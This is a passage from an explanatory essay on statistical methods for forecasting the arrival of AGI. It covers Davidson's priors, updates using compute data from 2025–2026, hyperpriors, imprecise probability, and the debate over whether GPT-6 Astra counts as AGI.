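The start date and the number of virtual successes matter more when we count researcher-years or computing power than when we count years, because the failure to develop AGI so far is more surprising. With a yearly first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2020 was 82% if we count years, 65% if we count researcher-years and 61% if we count computing power. Halving the number of virtual successes lowers Davidson's researcher-year estimate from 7.9% to 5.8%, while moving the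 start to 2000 raises it to about 10%. He takes both possibilities seriously and treats them as roughly cancelling out.

### Davidson's spending paths and what happened after 2020

Davidson called the low path, in which the largest training run costs $100 million in 2036, conservative. Actual spending had passed that level by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates cost $490 million to train.

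Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) opened to forecasters in September 2025, Grok 4 had the highest published estimate of training compute, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A year later Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. Grok 4 therefore used roughly 1,700 times as much computing power as GPT-3, which amounts to 745 trials. The low path included only 770 trials by 2036.

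Davidson's formula gives new answers to the 2036 question if we put in Grok 4 and assume it is the largest run up to the end of 2026. Neither Davidson nor Epoch AI reported these recalculations. All of them use a yearly first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and, for computing power, X = 5.

| Trial and assumption about growth | Failed trials by the end of 2026 | Trials to come by the end of 2036 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
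|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 70 | 10 | 2.6% |
| Researcher-years, growing 11% a year | 734 | 105 | 5.0% |
| Computing power, Davidson's $100 million path | about 4,830 | 27 | 0.2% |
| Computing power, Davidson's $100 billion path | about 4,830 | 721 | 6.1% |
| Computing power, $100 billion and recent chip improvement | about 4,830 | 935 | 7.7% |
| Computing power, growing fivefold every year | about 4,830 | 1,617 | 12.7% |

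On the $100 billion path, the probability has halved since 2020, from 12% to 6%, even though computing power grew faster than a steady rise along that path would have required. Faster growth makes trials happen earlier, and each trial that passes without AGI counts as a failure. If the total for 2036 is fixed, reaching half of it early leaves only the other half for the remaining years. The 0.2% on the low path is the extreme case, and it is not credible because it assumes that computing power will hardly grow for a decade.

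So fast growth since 2020 raises the forecast only if it also changes what we expect by 2036. There is some reason to revise the expected path upwards. Davidson's assumption about prices implies about 33% more computing power per dollar each year, whereas Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the improvement in AI chips since 2023 at 49% a year. If that rate holds for ten years and spending rises from $490 million to $100 billion, the forecast is the 7.7% in the table.

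The last row is implausible as a forecast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a single training run would cost about $135 trillion in ten years, roughly the size of today's world economy, so growth has to slow well before then. Epoch AI thinks it could slow after 2027, because about a third of the increase in computing power since 2018 has come from longer training runs, which developers can't keep extending indefinitely. They could use more chips instead.

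Spending also depends partly on progress towards AGI. Davidson thought spending of $100 billion was plausible only if earlier systems had shown promising and profitable results. A forecaster who now adopts the high-spending path because investment has boomed is therefore using some of the evidence about capabilities that Davidson's framework was meant to exclude.

### Whether the largest training run is the right thing to count

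The published record for the largest training run may be out of date. Companies often keep training details secret, and Epoch AI bases its Grok 4 figure largely on vague public statements by xAI. Epoch AI also reports that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so larger runs are possible. The trend in training compute for the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. If the largest run has grown that much since GPT-3, about 540 trials remain on the $100 billion path, and the estimate falls from 6.1% to 4.5%.

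Smaller errors in estimates of computing power hardly matter, because each trial is a fixed percentage increase in computing power. When developers disclose too little to calculate computing power directly, Epoch AI infers it from benchmark scores. In tests on models whose true figures it knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size in the Grok 4 estimate would equal 79 trials and change the 6.1% by about 0.7 percentage points.

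More seriously, the published record, taken at face value, contains no trials between July 2025 and September 2026. AI research didn't stop in those months, and the leading score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has been rising by 14 points a year. Secrecy may explain some of this gap, but the largest run was always a stand-in for all the computing power that goes into AI research and development. Davidson would have preferred to count that total, but chose the largest run because it is easier to measure and predict.

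Grok 4 shows why the substitute can fail. It learned from more data in its initial training than any earlier model, yet according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The same article describes companies spending heavily on experiments to find better training methods before they commit to a large run. These experiments add to the total computing power used in research without setting a record for the size of a training run.

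Better methods also achieve more with the same computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a commentator from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, who said in a personal capacity that a very large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency gains rather than more computing power. Davidson's compute trials leave out those gains. His researcher-year trials include them indirectly, as something researchers produce, but leave out the extra computing power those researchers now have.

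## Combining several priors, or reporting a range

A first-trial probability of 1/300 can give answers to the 2036 question from 2.6% to almost 8%, depending on whether a forecaster counts years, researcher-years or computing power. Using other first-trial probabilities widens the range. A forecaster who can't settle on one prior can average several or report the range of answers they give.

### How a hyperprior works

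A hyperprior is a set of weights over several priors. The forecaster chooses the weights before counting any failures, then updates them by Bayes' theorem, treating each prior as a hypothesis.

Suppose someone in 1956 puts equal weight on first-trial probabilities of 1/2, 1/100 and 1/1000, each with yearly trials and one virtual success. To update, they multiply each weight by the probability of 70 failures under that prior. The three products add up to 51.1%, and dividing each product by this total gives the new weights.

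| First-trial probability | Starting weight | Chance of 70 failures | Product | New weight | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 33.3% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 1% | 12.3% |
| 1/100 | 33.3% | 59% | 19.5% | 38% | 5.6% |
| 1/1000 | 33.3% | 93% | 31.2% | 61% | 0.9% |

The average of the last column is 6.3% with the starting weights and 2.8% with the new weights. Most of the drop comes from Laplace's rule (the first row), which contributed about two-thirds of the 6.3% and now has almost no weight.

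Davidson argues that anyone who divides their belief among several priors has to update the weights on them, because fixed weights lead to inconsistent predictions. In the example, the forecaster would have said in 1956 that there was a 51.1% chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 and a 49.7% chance of none by the end of 2036. Dividing the second by the first gives 97.2%, so their original beliefs implied a 2.8% chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036 if none had arrived before then. The 6.3% they would now give with fixed weights contradicts those beliefs.

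The starting weights must not already reflect the failures to develop AGI. A forecaster who gives Laplace's rule a low weight because AGI didn't arrive in the 1950s, and then lowers the weight again for the same reason, counts the evidence twice. Nuño Sempere had the same worry about Davidson's first-trial probability, and double counting is just as hard to rule out here.

Mixing priors also makes failures count for more. The forecaster in the example starts with an average first-trial probability of 17%, and after 70 failures the chance for the next year is 0.29%. A single prior with the same starting point and one virtual success would give 1.3%. To match the mixture, it would need only about a fifth of a virtual success. Davidson considered raising the number of virtual successes to compensate, but found that an increase of about 0.2 would be enough with his inputs.

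Reweighting has little effect when the priors give the failures similar probabilities. Davidson's calculations, which count failures to the end of 2020, show how quickly the effect fades:

| Equal starting weight on | Chance of AGI by 2036, fixed weights | Chance of AGI by 2036, updated weights | Weights after the failures to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 and 1/100 | 13% | 10% | 17% and 83% |
| 1/100 and 1/1000 | 5.2% | 4.4% | 39% and 61% |
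| 1/1000 and 1/10,000 | 0.82% | 0.80% | 49% and 51% |

In the last row, 64 years of failure hardly distinguish a technology expected to take a thousand years from one expected to take ten thousand. Martin and colleagues discuss a general form of this problem, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "shattering". Evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses leaves their relative odds unchanged, however much of it there is. A Bayesian can reply that such evidence favours neither hypothesis. But the record of failure can then reduce the weight on optimistic priors while doing very little to distinguish between pessimistic ones.

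### Davidson's overall estimates

Davidson's final estimates are mixtures of this kind. Each combines two or three definitions of a trial with some weight on AGI being impossible.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start of the count | 1956 | 85% early, 15% late | 20% early, 80% late |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
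| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly growth in researcher-years | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

(Before rounding, the results for 2036 are 1.3%, 7.5% and 18%.)

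He set the weights by intuition and encourages readers to try their own. The weighting made little difference to his central estimate, since a plain average of the three trial definitions also gave 8%.

The failures have little effect on the low estimate. A first-trial probability of 1/1000 already made the failures to 2020 about 94% probable if trials are years and 90% probable if they are researcher-years, so observing them hardly changes the weights. In the high mixture, most of the count starts late, which removes many of the failures that would have lowered the estimate. Davidson considers both ends quite extreme because each combines several separate inputs that push the estimate in the same direction. The range from 1% to 18% is therefore not a confidence interval, and he attaches no probability to it.

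These estimates were made when 16 years remained until the end of 2036. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate would fall to 4.6%. Another year without AGI would lower it slightly further, so his mixture implies a probability of a little over 4% for AGI by 2036 if his projections of research and computing power still hold.

### The possibility that AGI never arrives

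Every prior with a constant yearly chance above zero makes AGI certain to arrive eventually. A forecaster can allow for AGI never arriving by adding a hypothesis under which every trial fails. Seventy failures have a probability of 1 under this hypothesis, so its weight can only rise until AGI arrives.

The rise can be small. If "never" starts at 10% and the other 90% is on a first-trial probability of 1/300, 70 failures raise the weight on "never" to

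0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.81) = 12%

and lower the answer to the 2036 question from 2.6% to 2.3%.

A much older rule of succession, proposed by J. B. S. Haldane in 1932, produces a far larger change. It gives half the starting weight to "never" and spreads the other half uniformly over p. This is different from his Beta(0, 0) prior. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) explain in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* that the rule addressed a problem with Laplace's, which gives a law without exceptions a probability of zero however often people confirm it. For example, computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but Laplace's rule still gives no chance that it holds for all even numbers above 2.

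Applied to AI, Haldane's rule starts with even odds between AGI never arriving and the uniform prior. The 70 failures have a probability of 1 if AGI never arrives and 1/71 under the uniform prior, so the Bayes factor (the ratio between them) is 71. The odds of "never" become 71 to 1, a probability of 71/72, or 98.6%. AGI can arrive only if "never" is false, which has a probability of 1/72. In that case, Laplace's rule gives a 1/72 chance of arrival next year, so the overall probability for next year is 1/5184. For the ten years to 2036, it is 1/72 × 10/81, or 0.17%.

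For any starting weight w on "never", the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

(1 − w) / ((n+2)(nw + 1))

Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that Haldane printed this formula with 1 instead of 1 − w in the numerator, probably by mistake. Under his version, even a person who was certain of the law would give an exception some chance. If w is 10% instead of 50%, the chance for next year is 1/640, still far below the 1/72 from Laplace's rule.

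So the starting weight explains only part of the gap between 12% and 98.6%. The rest comes from the prior that competes with "never". Wagenmakers and colleagues extend Haldane's rule to a family of beta priors that includes Davidson's priors with one virtual success. For a first-trial probability of 1/N, the Bayes factor in favour of "never" after 70 failures is

1 + 70/(N−1)

Seventy years without AGI multiplies the odds that it is impossible by 71 under the uniform prior, which has a first-trial probability of 1/2, but by only 1.23 under a prior with a first-trial probability of 1/300. Someone who always expected AGI to take centuries learns almost nothing about whether it is possible from 70 years without it.

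| First-trial probability if AGI is possible | 2036 answer, no weight on "never" | Weight on "never" rises from 10% to | 2036 answer | Weight on "never" rises from 50% to | 2036 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 11% | 0.8% | 52% | 0.4% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 12% | 2.3% | 55% | 1.2% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 16% | 4.7% | 63% | 2.1% |
| 1/20 | 10.1% | 34% | 6.6% | 82% | 1.8% |
| 1/2 | 12.3% | 89% | 1.4% | 98.6% | 0.17% |

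The answers rise and then fall as the first-trial probability increases. Davidson found the same pattern when he started with a 20% weight on "never" and counted failures through 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the weight on "never" grew to 67%. He considers such a large update implausible and takes it as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

Haldane's rule fits Goldbach's conjecture better than it fits AI. If the conjecture were false, there would be no particular reason to expect the first exception to lie beyond 4 × 10¹⁸, so each check up to that number tested the conjecture. The failure to build AGI in 1960 didn't test whether AGI was possible, because nearly everyone should have expected that failure either way. A 50% prior probability that AGI will never be built is also hard to defend, because human brains show that general intelligence can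 exist.

A weight of 10% or 20% on "never" is easier to accept, especially since "never" can also mean "not for a very long time". Davidson uses it partly in this way, raising the weight a little to cover the possibility that AGI requires so many independent achievements that a century of work had almost no chance of completing them.

### Keeping a set of priors

A forecast that uses a hyperprior still produces a single number. Imprecise probability instead represents a person's beliefs as a set of probability distributions. The person updates each distribution by Bayes' theorem and reports the lowest and highest results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion.

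The main argument for reporting a range is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. The philosopher James M. Joyce would give heads a probability of exactly 0.5 for the fair coin in the comparison by Davidson's reviewer, and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the unfamiliar one. Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference in evidence shows up when new evidence arrives, because a probability based on a hundred tosses hardly changes after one more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but notes that it doesn't justify the common preference for betting on the familiar coin.

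Another argument builds on the difficulty of choosing a scale for a uniform prior. The philosopher Jake Chandler considers someone who has suspended judgement about a quantity X. They should presumably treat equal intervals of X alike, and should also have suspended judgement about 1/X, which describes the same thing. As with p and p², no single prior can be uniform over both. The set of all possible priors does treat equal intervals alike on both scales, so a forecaster who uses this set doesn't have to choose between the yearly chance of AGI and the waiting time as the scale.

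The statistician Peter Walley's imprecise beta model applies the idea to repeated trials. It contains every prior of the form

Beta(st, s(1−t)), with t anywhere between 0 and 1

A forecaster can report a range by fixing s, the number of imagined observations in the prior, and letting t, the probability of AGI in the first year, vary between 0 and 1. After 70 years without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next year is st/(s+70), which ranges from 0 to s/(s+70).

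For the 2036 question with s = 1, the probability approaches 0 as t approaches 0. As t approaches 1, the posterior approaches Beta(1, 70), under which the chance of ten more failures is 70/80, so the upper end of the range is 12.5%. With s = 2, the chance of ten more failures at the upper end is (70 × 71)/(80 × 81), or 77%, so the range is 0% to 23%.

The first range has the same upper end as the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule. Someone who adopts it can say that 70 years of failure make a chance above 12.5% unreasonable, without claiming to know anything more. But they still have to choose s, and doubling it almost doubles the upper limit. Both ranges include Davidson's 2.6%, although his prior isn't in either set. His prior has a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, which makes it equivalent to 300 imagined observations.

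A forecaster can also build a set of priors from Davidson's preferred inputs. With yearly trials from 1956, first-trial probabilities from 1/1000 to 1/100, and between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes, the resulting forecasts range from 0.9% to 5.6%. This range is much narrower than Walley's because it relies on Davidson's comparisons with other technologies.

### The case for imprecise AI forecasts

Anthony DiGiovanni argued for imprecise forecasts of AGI in the online discussion of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress with quantitative timeline forecasts. He argued that when forecasters choose numbers by intuition, their intuition is reliable only if it has been trained, and they get almost no feedback on the arrival of AGI. They also continue to disagree after long discussion. Good forecasting records in other fields show that people can be accurate to some degree of precision on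 some questions, but it is unclear how far this carries over to AGI.

A forecast can be precise in DiGiovanni's sense even if its distribution is wide, since a forecaster can spread probability over a whole century and still be very precise about the median. DiGiovanni advises modellers to notice when they have no reason to prefer one input over another. If a modeller hesitates between 40 and 50 for some median and can't say which reasons are stronger, they should keep both and everything in between. He still accepts some judgements. For example, he trusts his impression that progress is too fast for a median arrival date of 2060, because it rests on years of reading about the question.

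Other participants replied that intelligence analysts and prediction markets routinely use intuitive estimates, often successfully, and that DiGiovanni's argument would count against giving medians for any unprecedented event. One person who worked on the forecast agreed that nobody can specify the inputs precisely, but thought the model was worth having because it set out the reasoning behind the forecasters' beliefs. DiGiovanni answered that if those beliefs are imprecise, the forecasters would be more open about them if they reported a range.

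His broader position appears in *Should you go with your best guess?*, which asks whether we should always be able to say that one outcome is more likely, less likely or exactly as likely as another. If we can't, Davidson's range of 1% to 18% may be more informative than his central estimate of 8%. The 8% depends on weights that he set by intuition, and he gives no reason why 30%, 30%, 30% and 10% are better than many nearby combinations. But readers can't tell from the range alone that Davidson considers its ends extreme.

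### Objections to imprecise probability

The lower end of Walley's range stays at zero no matter how many years pass without AGI, an example of what philosophers call belief inertia. If someone's probability for a hypothesis can be anything from 0 to 1, it can still be anything from 0 to 1 after any ordinary evidence, because for every possible posterior there is a prior that leads to it. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the problem is widespread.

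This problem is especially severe for AGI. If someone tosses an unfamiliar coin n times and sees one head, the lower limit on the probability of heads on the next toss rises from zero to 1/(n+s). The first success in building AGI would raise the lower limit in the same way, but too late to help forecast when that success will happen.

This did not trouble Walley, who regarded complete ignorance as a trivial state from which nobody should expect to learn much. He thought that a set of priors just short of complete ignorance could give reasonable results. Suppose a forecaster puts between 5% and 20% of the weight on AGI being impossible, and the rest on a first-trial probability of 1/300. After 70 failures, the weight on impossibility lies between 6% and 24%, and the answer to the 2036 question lies between 2.0% and 2.5%. If the initial weight could be anything from 0% to 100%, the answer would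 lie between 0% and 2.6%. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further, arguing that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief.

*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* presents a dilemma for people who adopted imprecise probability to avoid going beyond their evidence. They either remain unable to learn from new evidence or exclude extreme priors that their evidence doesn't rule out. The philosopher Seamus Bradley is more optimistic. He argues that some imprecise models do better than any single prior when judged on whether they are coherent, allow learning and give the same result however the problem is described.

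Another proposal is to discard any prior that gave the evidence a very low probability. This would help in many cases, but it would not raise the lower limit for AGI. Among all priors with one virtual success, discarding those that gave 70 failures less than a 5% chance removes first-trial probabilities above about 21%, and lowers the highest answer only from 12.5% to 12%. The priors that keep the lower limit at zero all remain, because they gave the failures a probability close to 1.

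A range can also fail to guide decisions. Suppose a precaution saves 20 times its cost if AGI arrives by the end of 2036, so it is worth taking if the chance exceeds 5%. A forecaster who puts the chance at 2.6% should decline it. A forecaster whose range is 0.9% to 5.6%, or 0% to 12.5%, can't tell from the range whether to take it.

The philosopher Adam Elga developed this into a well-known argument that probabilities should be single numbers. A person is offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin they know nothing about. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each bet has an expected value anywhere between −10 and 15, so the person may reasonably refuse each. But taking both guarantees a profit of 5. Elga claimed that every decision rule for imprecise probabilities would allow the person to refuse both.

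Chandler, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, found a rule that does forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction. Bradley and Katie Steele replied that this rule leads to odd choices in other cases. They think rules that merely permit refusing both bets are acceptable, and add that Elga's reasoning, if sound, would also show that any two goods can be compared. These replies weaken Elga's argument considerably, but a forecaster who reports a range still has to tell decision-makers how to use it.

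Roger White objects that evidence can make a range wider. Suppose someone who knows whether a statement X is true covers the markings on a fair coin, then writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. They toss the coin and it lands with "X" showing, which means it landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false. For an observer who knows nothing about X, the probability of heads was exactly one half before the toss and is now the whole range from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if "not X" had come up. White finds it absurd to hold a definite probability while knowing that either result will replace it with a range.

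Joyce and others reply that the two results leave the observer with different sets of distributions, even though both sets give heads the same range of probabilities. Learning the result also changes the probability of heads in every distribution except those that gave X a probability of exactly one half. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion are rational under a much broader class of theories, so imprecise probability isn't the cause. A forecaster's range for AGI could therefore reasonably widen when they learn of a result without knowing whether it brings AGI closer.

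### A method without a prior

Martin and colleagues' prior-free method, which they call possibilistic, also produces lower and upper probabilities. They use it instead of Bayesian updating, under which a lower probability that starts at zero stays at zero.

To grade a value of p on a scale from 0 to 1, they first calculate its relative likelihood, which is the probability it gives the data divided by the highest probability that any value could give. The grade is a p-value, meaning the probability of getting data with a relative likelihood at least as low as that of the actual data if that value of p were the true one. If the model is right, the true value of p gets a grade of 5% or less in at most 5% of repetitions.

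In the sunrise problem with ten successes out of ten, the probabilities of success with grades above 5% run from 0.733 to 1. Applied to 70 years without AGI, the same formula gives the highest possible grade to every yearly chance of AGI from zero to about 0.5%. The grade falls to 5% at a yearly chance of about 4.3%, close to the exact frequentist limit of 4.19%.

The method differs most from Bayesian updating when a hypothesis covers many values of p. A Bayesian adds up the probabilities of those values, so many values that each explain the data only moderately well can together become very probable. Martin and colleagues instead take the highest grade among those values as the hypothesis's upper probability. The lower probability is one minus the highest grade among the values outside the hypothesis, so it is above zero only when all of those outside values have grades below one.

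This method gives "AGI will never arrive" an upper probability of 1, because nothing in the record counts against it, and a lower probability of 0, because nothing specifically supports it over the many small positive yearly chances that fit the record equally well. Haldane's rule gives it 98.6% on the same evidence, and the difference comes entirely from his prior.

But without a prior, the method can't use what people know about other technologies. Martin and colleagues concede that assuming no prior knowledge is unrealistic, though they consider it more reasonable than assuming that a precise prior can express what people know. They are still working on ways to include partial knowledge. In AGI forecasts, that kind of knowledge accounts for most of the difference between 12.3% and 2.6%.

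## How a one-time event differs from a run of coin flips

A forecaster who can keep flipping a coin doesn't need to choose the right prior, because the flips eventually outweigh any reasonable one. After 7 heads in 10 flips, a uniform prior and Beta(50, 50) give estimates 15 percentage points apart. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the estimates are 70.0% and 68.2%. With the same share of heads in 100,000 flips, the gap would be 0.02 points. Three theorems explain why the prior's influence fades, but most of the conditions that make them useful for a coin don't hold for AGI.

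### Why priors wash out

De Finetti's theorem replaces the assumption of a fixed chance p with a judgement about order. A person treats trials as exchangeable if they consider every ordering of the same results equally likely. Two heads and a tail, for example, must have the same probability whether the tail comes first, second or last. As Zabell recounts, Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that anyone who treats an endless series of trials as exchangeable must expect the share of successes to settle at some limit. Their forecasts will also match those of someone who believes the chance is constant but unknown and puts a prior on it.

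After enough flips, someone who treats a coin's flips as exchangeable will put almost all their belief close to the observed share of heads, unless their prior ruled that share out. Someone certain that the coin is fair also treats its flips as exchangeable, but would still be certain it is fair after seeing 700 heads in 1,000 flips.

By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior approaches a normal distribution as independent trials with the same p accumulate. This distribution is centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate and its spread doesn't depend on the prior, so credible intervals come to agree with confidence intervals. The theorem requires a fixed number of unknowns, data whose probabilities change smoothly with p, a true value that isn't at the edge of the possible range, and a prior density that is continuous and positive around that value. For the coin, the standard deviation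 after 1,000 flips is 1.4 percentage points, so the remaining 1.8-point gap between the estimates from the two priors still matters. After 100,000 flips, the gap is only about a seventh of a standard deviation.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result in 1962 about two people who watch the same record grow. They don't have to treat the trials as exchangeable or believe in a constant chance. They only have to agree on which events have zero probability. Each can then be certain that their forecasts of the whole remaining future will eventually become arbitrarily close. But the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, and the certainty is relative to each person's own beliefs, which may be wrong. The condition resembles a maxim that *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) attributes to Epicurus, never to disregard a theory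 consistent with the observations.

### Years of research are not exchangeable

Nineteenth-century writers discussed exchangeability in terms of an urn. George Boole pointed out that the rule of succession applies only if observing an event is like drawing a ball from an urn, and William Stanley Jevons later compared nature to an infinite ballot-box. Zabell credits the philosopher W. E. Johnson with making the comparison precise in 1924: observations are like draws from an urn to the extent that we consider every order of the results equally likely.

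By this standard, years of AI research are poor trials. Someone who considered them exchangeable in 1956 would have had to think success as likely in 1957 as in 2036, even though funding, the number of researchers and the knowledge they start from were bound to change. Davidson tries to find trials that are closer to exchangeable by using percentage increases in research effort or computing power, but treating those increases as equal is also a judgement.

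Failures can raise a forecast as well as lower it, even when the trials are exchangeable. Suppose researchers have 100 approaches to try, one a year in random order, and exactly one of them works. These trials are exchangeable, but after 70 failures the chance of success in the next year has risen from 1/100 to 1/30, and the chance of success within the next ten years is 1/3. Zabell notes that de Finetti's general rule of succession covers such cases, because it allows any prior over the contents of the urn.

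In an infinite exchangeable series, a failure can never raise the chance that the next trial succeeds. Few people think they could list every possible approach to AGI, so it is reasonable to let failures lower the forecast, though this is a belief about research that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

### Only failures, and at most one success

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem doesn't help forecast AGI because nobody has observed a success. The maximum-likelihood estimate is zero, at the edge of the range, so the posterior isn't bell-shaped. A common rule of thumb is to use a normal approximation only with at least ten expected successes. If the true chance were 1/300 a year, that would take 3,000 years of trials, which would have to continue after each success. Because the first success ends the series, such data could only come from many separate histories of AI research.

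We also can't check exchangeability, because the series ends at the first success. A statistician who doubts that a coin's chance of heads is constant can compare the first 500 flips with the last 500. A record of AI research can only be a run of failures, possibly followed by one success. If we moved that success earlier, the record would show researchers failing to develop AGI in years when it already existed.

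The Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies to two forecasters who use first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000, since both are certain that AGI will arrive eventually. But the agreement it guarantees isn't useful to them, because they are sure to agree only once AGI exists and both have seen it. The theorem doesn't guarantee any agreement in the years before that, because both assign zero probability to an endless run of failures.

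Some forecasters never come to agree while the failures continue. The uniform prior now gives AGI twice the chance of arriving next year that the Jeffreys prior does, and it would still do so after 7,000 failures (1/7,002 against 1/14,002). However long the record, the uniform prior gives about a 50% chance that AGI will take at least as long again as it already has, and the Jeffreys prior gives about 71%. The theorem's condition isn't met when one forecaster gives some probability to AGI never arriving and the other gives it none.

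Forecasters who share information don't always move closer together. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters, people with a strong record on shorter-range questions. Participants discussed their reasons in teams and revised their forecasts. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the spread of superforecasters' estimates for the date of "advanced AI" narrowed by 38%, while the spread among AI experts widened by 35%. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. Only nine AI experts answered, so their figures are rough, but a large gap clearly remained after months of argument over the same evidence.

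### The weight of non-arrival as evidence

Seventy years without AGI are only weak evidence for one cautious prior over another. With one virtual success, the probability of 70 straight failures is 93% if the first-trial probability is 1/1000 and 59% if it is 1/100, which gives a Bayes factor of 1.6. This is about as strong as the evidence that 7 heads in 10 flips gave for the biased coin over the fair one. It falls in the weakest grade on Jeffreys's scale, which covers Bayes factors below about 3.2. However, the same failures favour 1/1000 over Laplace's 1/2 by a factor of 66, which is very strong evidence on that scale.

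| Failed years | Bayes factor for 1/1000 over 1/100 | Bayes factor for 1/1000 over 1/2 | Next year's chance under 1/100, divided by that under 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 11 | 9.2 |
| 70 | 1.6 | 66 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 500 | 1.8 |
| 8,900 | 9.2 | 898 | 1.1 |

The two cautious priors, 1/100 and 1/1000, would need about 8,900 failed years before their estimates for the next year agreed to within 10%. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the uniform prior and Beta(50, 50) agree that closely after a little over 200 flips. No run of failures, however long, could favour the 1/1000 prior over the 1/100 prior by more than a factor of about 10.

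Ten more years of failure, to the end of 2036, would multiply the odds in favour of 1/1000 over 1/100 by only 1.05. A success in 2027 would favour 1/100 by a factor of 6.3, enough to outweigh all 70 failures. Unless AGI arrives or they consider other evidence, the forecasters who now give 0.9% and 5.6% for the 2036 question will therefore disagree almost as much in 2036 as they do today.

### Disputes over whether AGI has arrived

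People can easily agree on whether a coin landed heads, but they already disagree about whether AGI exists. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to around this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on 6 September that AGI had arrived, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026).

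Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, but he was answering a much narrower question. Jacobs (2026) explains in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* that Huang's interviewer had defined AGI as a system able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang agreed that this was possible now, but noted that the definition didn't require the company to last. He put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

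AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence in September. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", but Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company's launch materials made no formal claim of reaching AGI.

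Much of the dispute concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI system has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar game-like environments. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its internal reasoning between requests. The foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence to call it AGI was lacking, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports. The foundation's reason was that the test's closed environments and fixed rules don't capture the complexity of the real world.

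The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also dissented. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written on launch day, he called the model impressive but said that success on the test was no proof of AGI, and predicted many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He later objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). He estimated that Astra met one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Diario TI rightly adds that the list is a proposal, not an accepted standard.

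The sceptics have the better case under Davidson's definition, which requires AI to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows. That score is hard to reconcile with the definition, although it is only rough evidence without a human score for comparison. Neither Brockman nor Huang argued that Astra meets a definition this strict. A forecaster who uses Davidson's definition can therefore still count 2026 as a failed trial if nothing changes before the end of the year.

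Even a small doubt about whether AGI already exists can affect a forecast more than the prior does. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that an existing system meets the definition, and otherwise accepts the 2.6% that follows from a first-trial probability of 1/300. Their probability that AGI will exist by the end of 2036 is then 7.5%, and two-thirds of that comes from the chance that it exists already.

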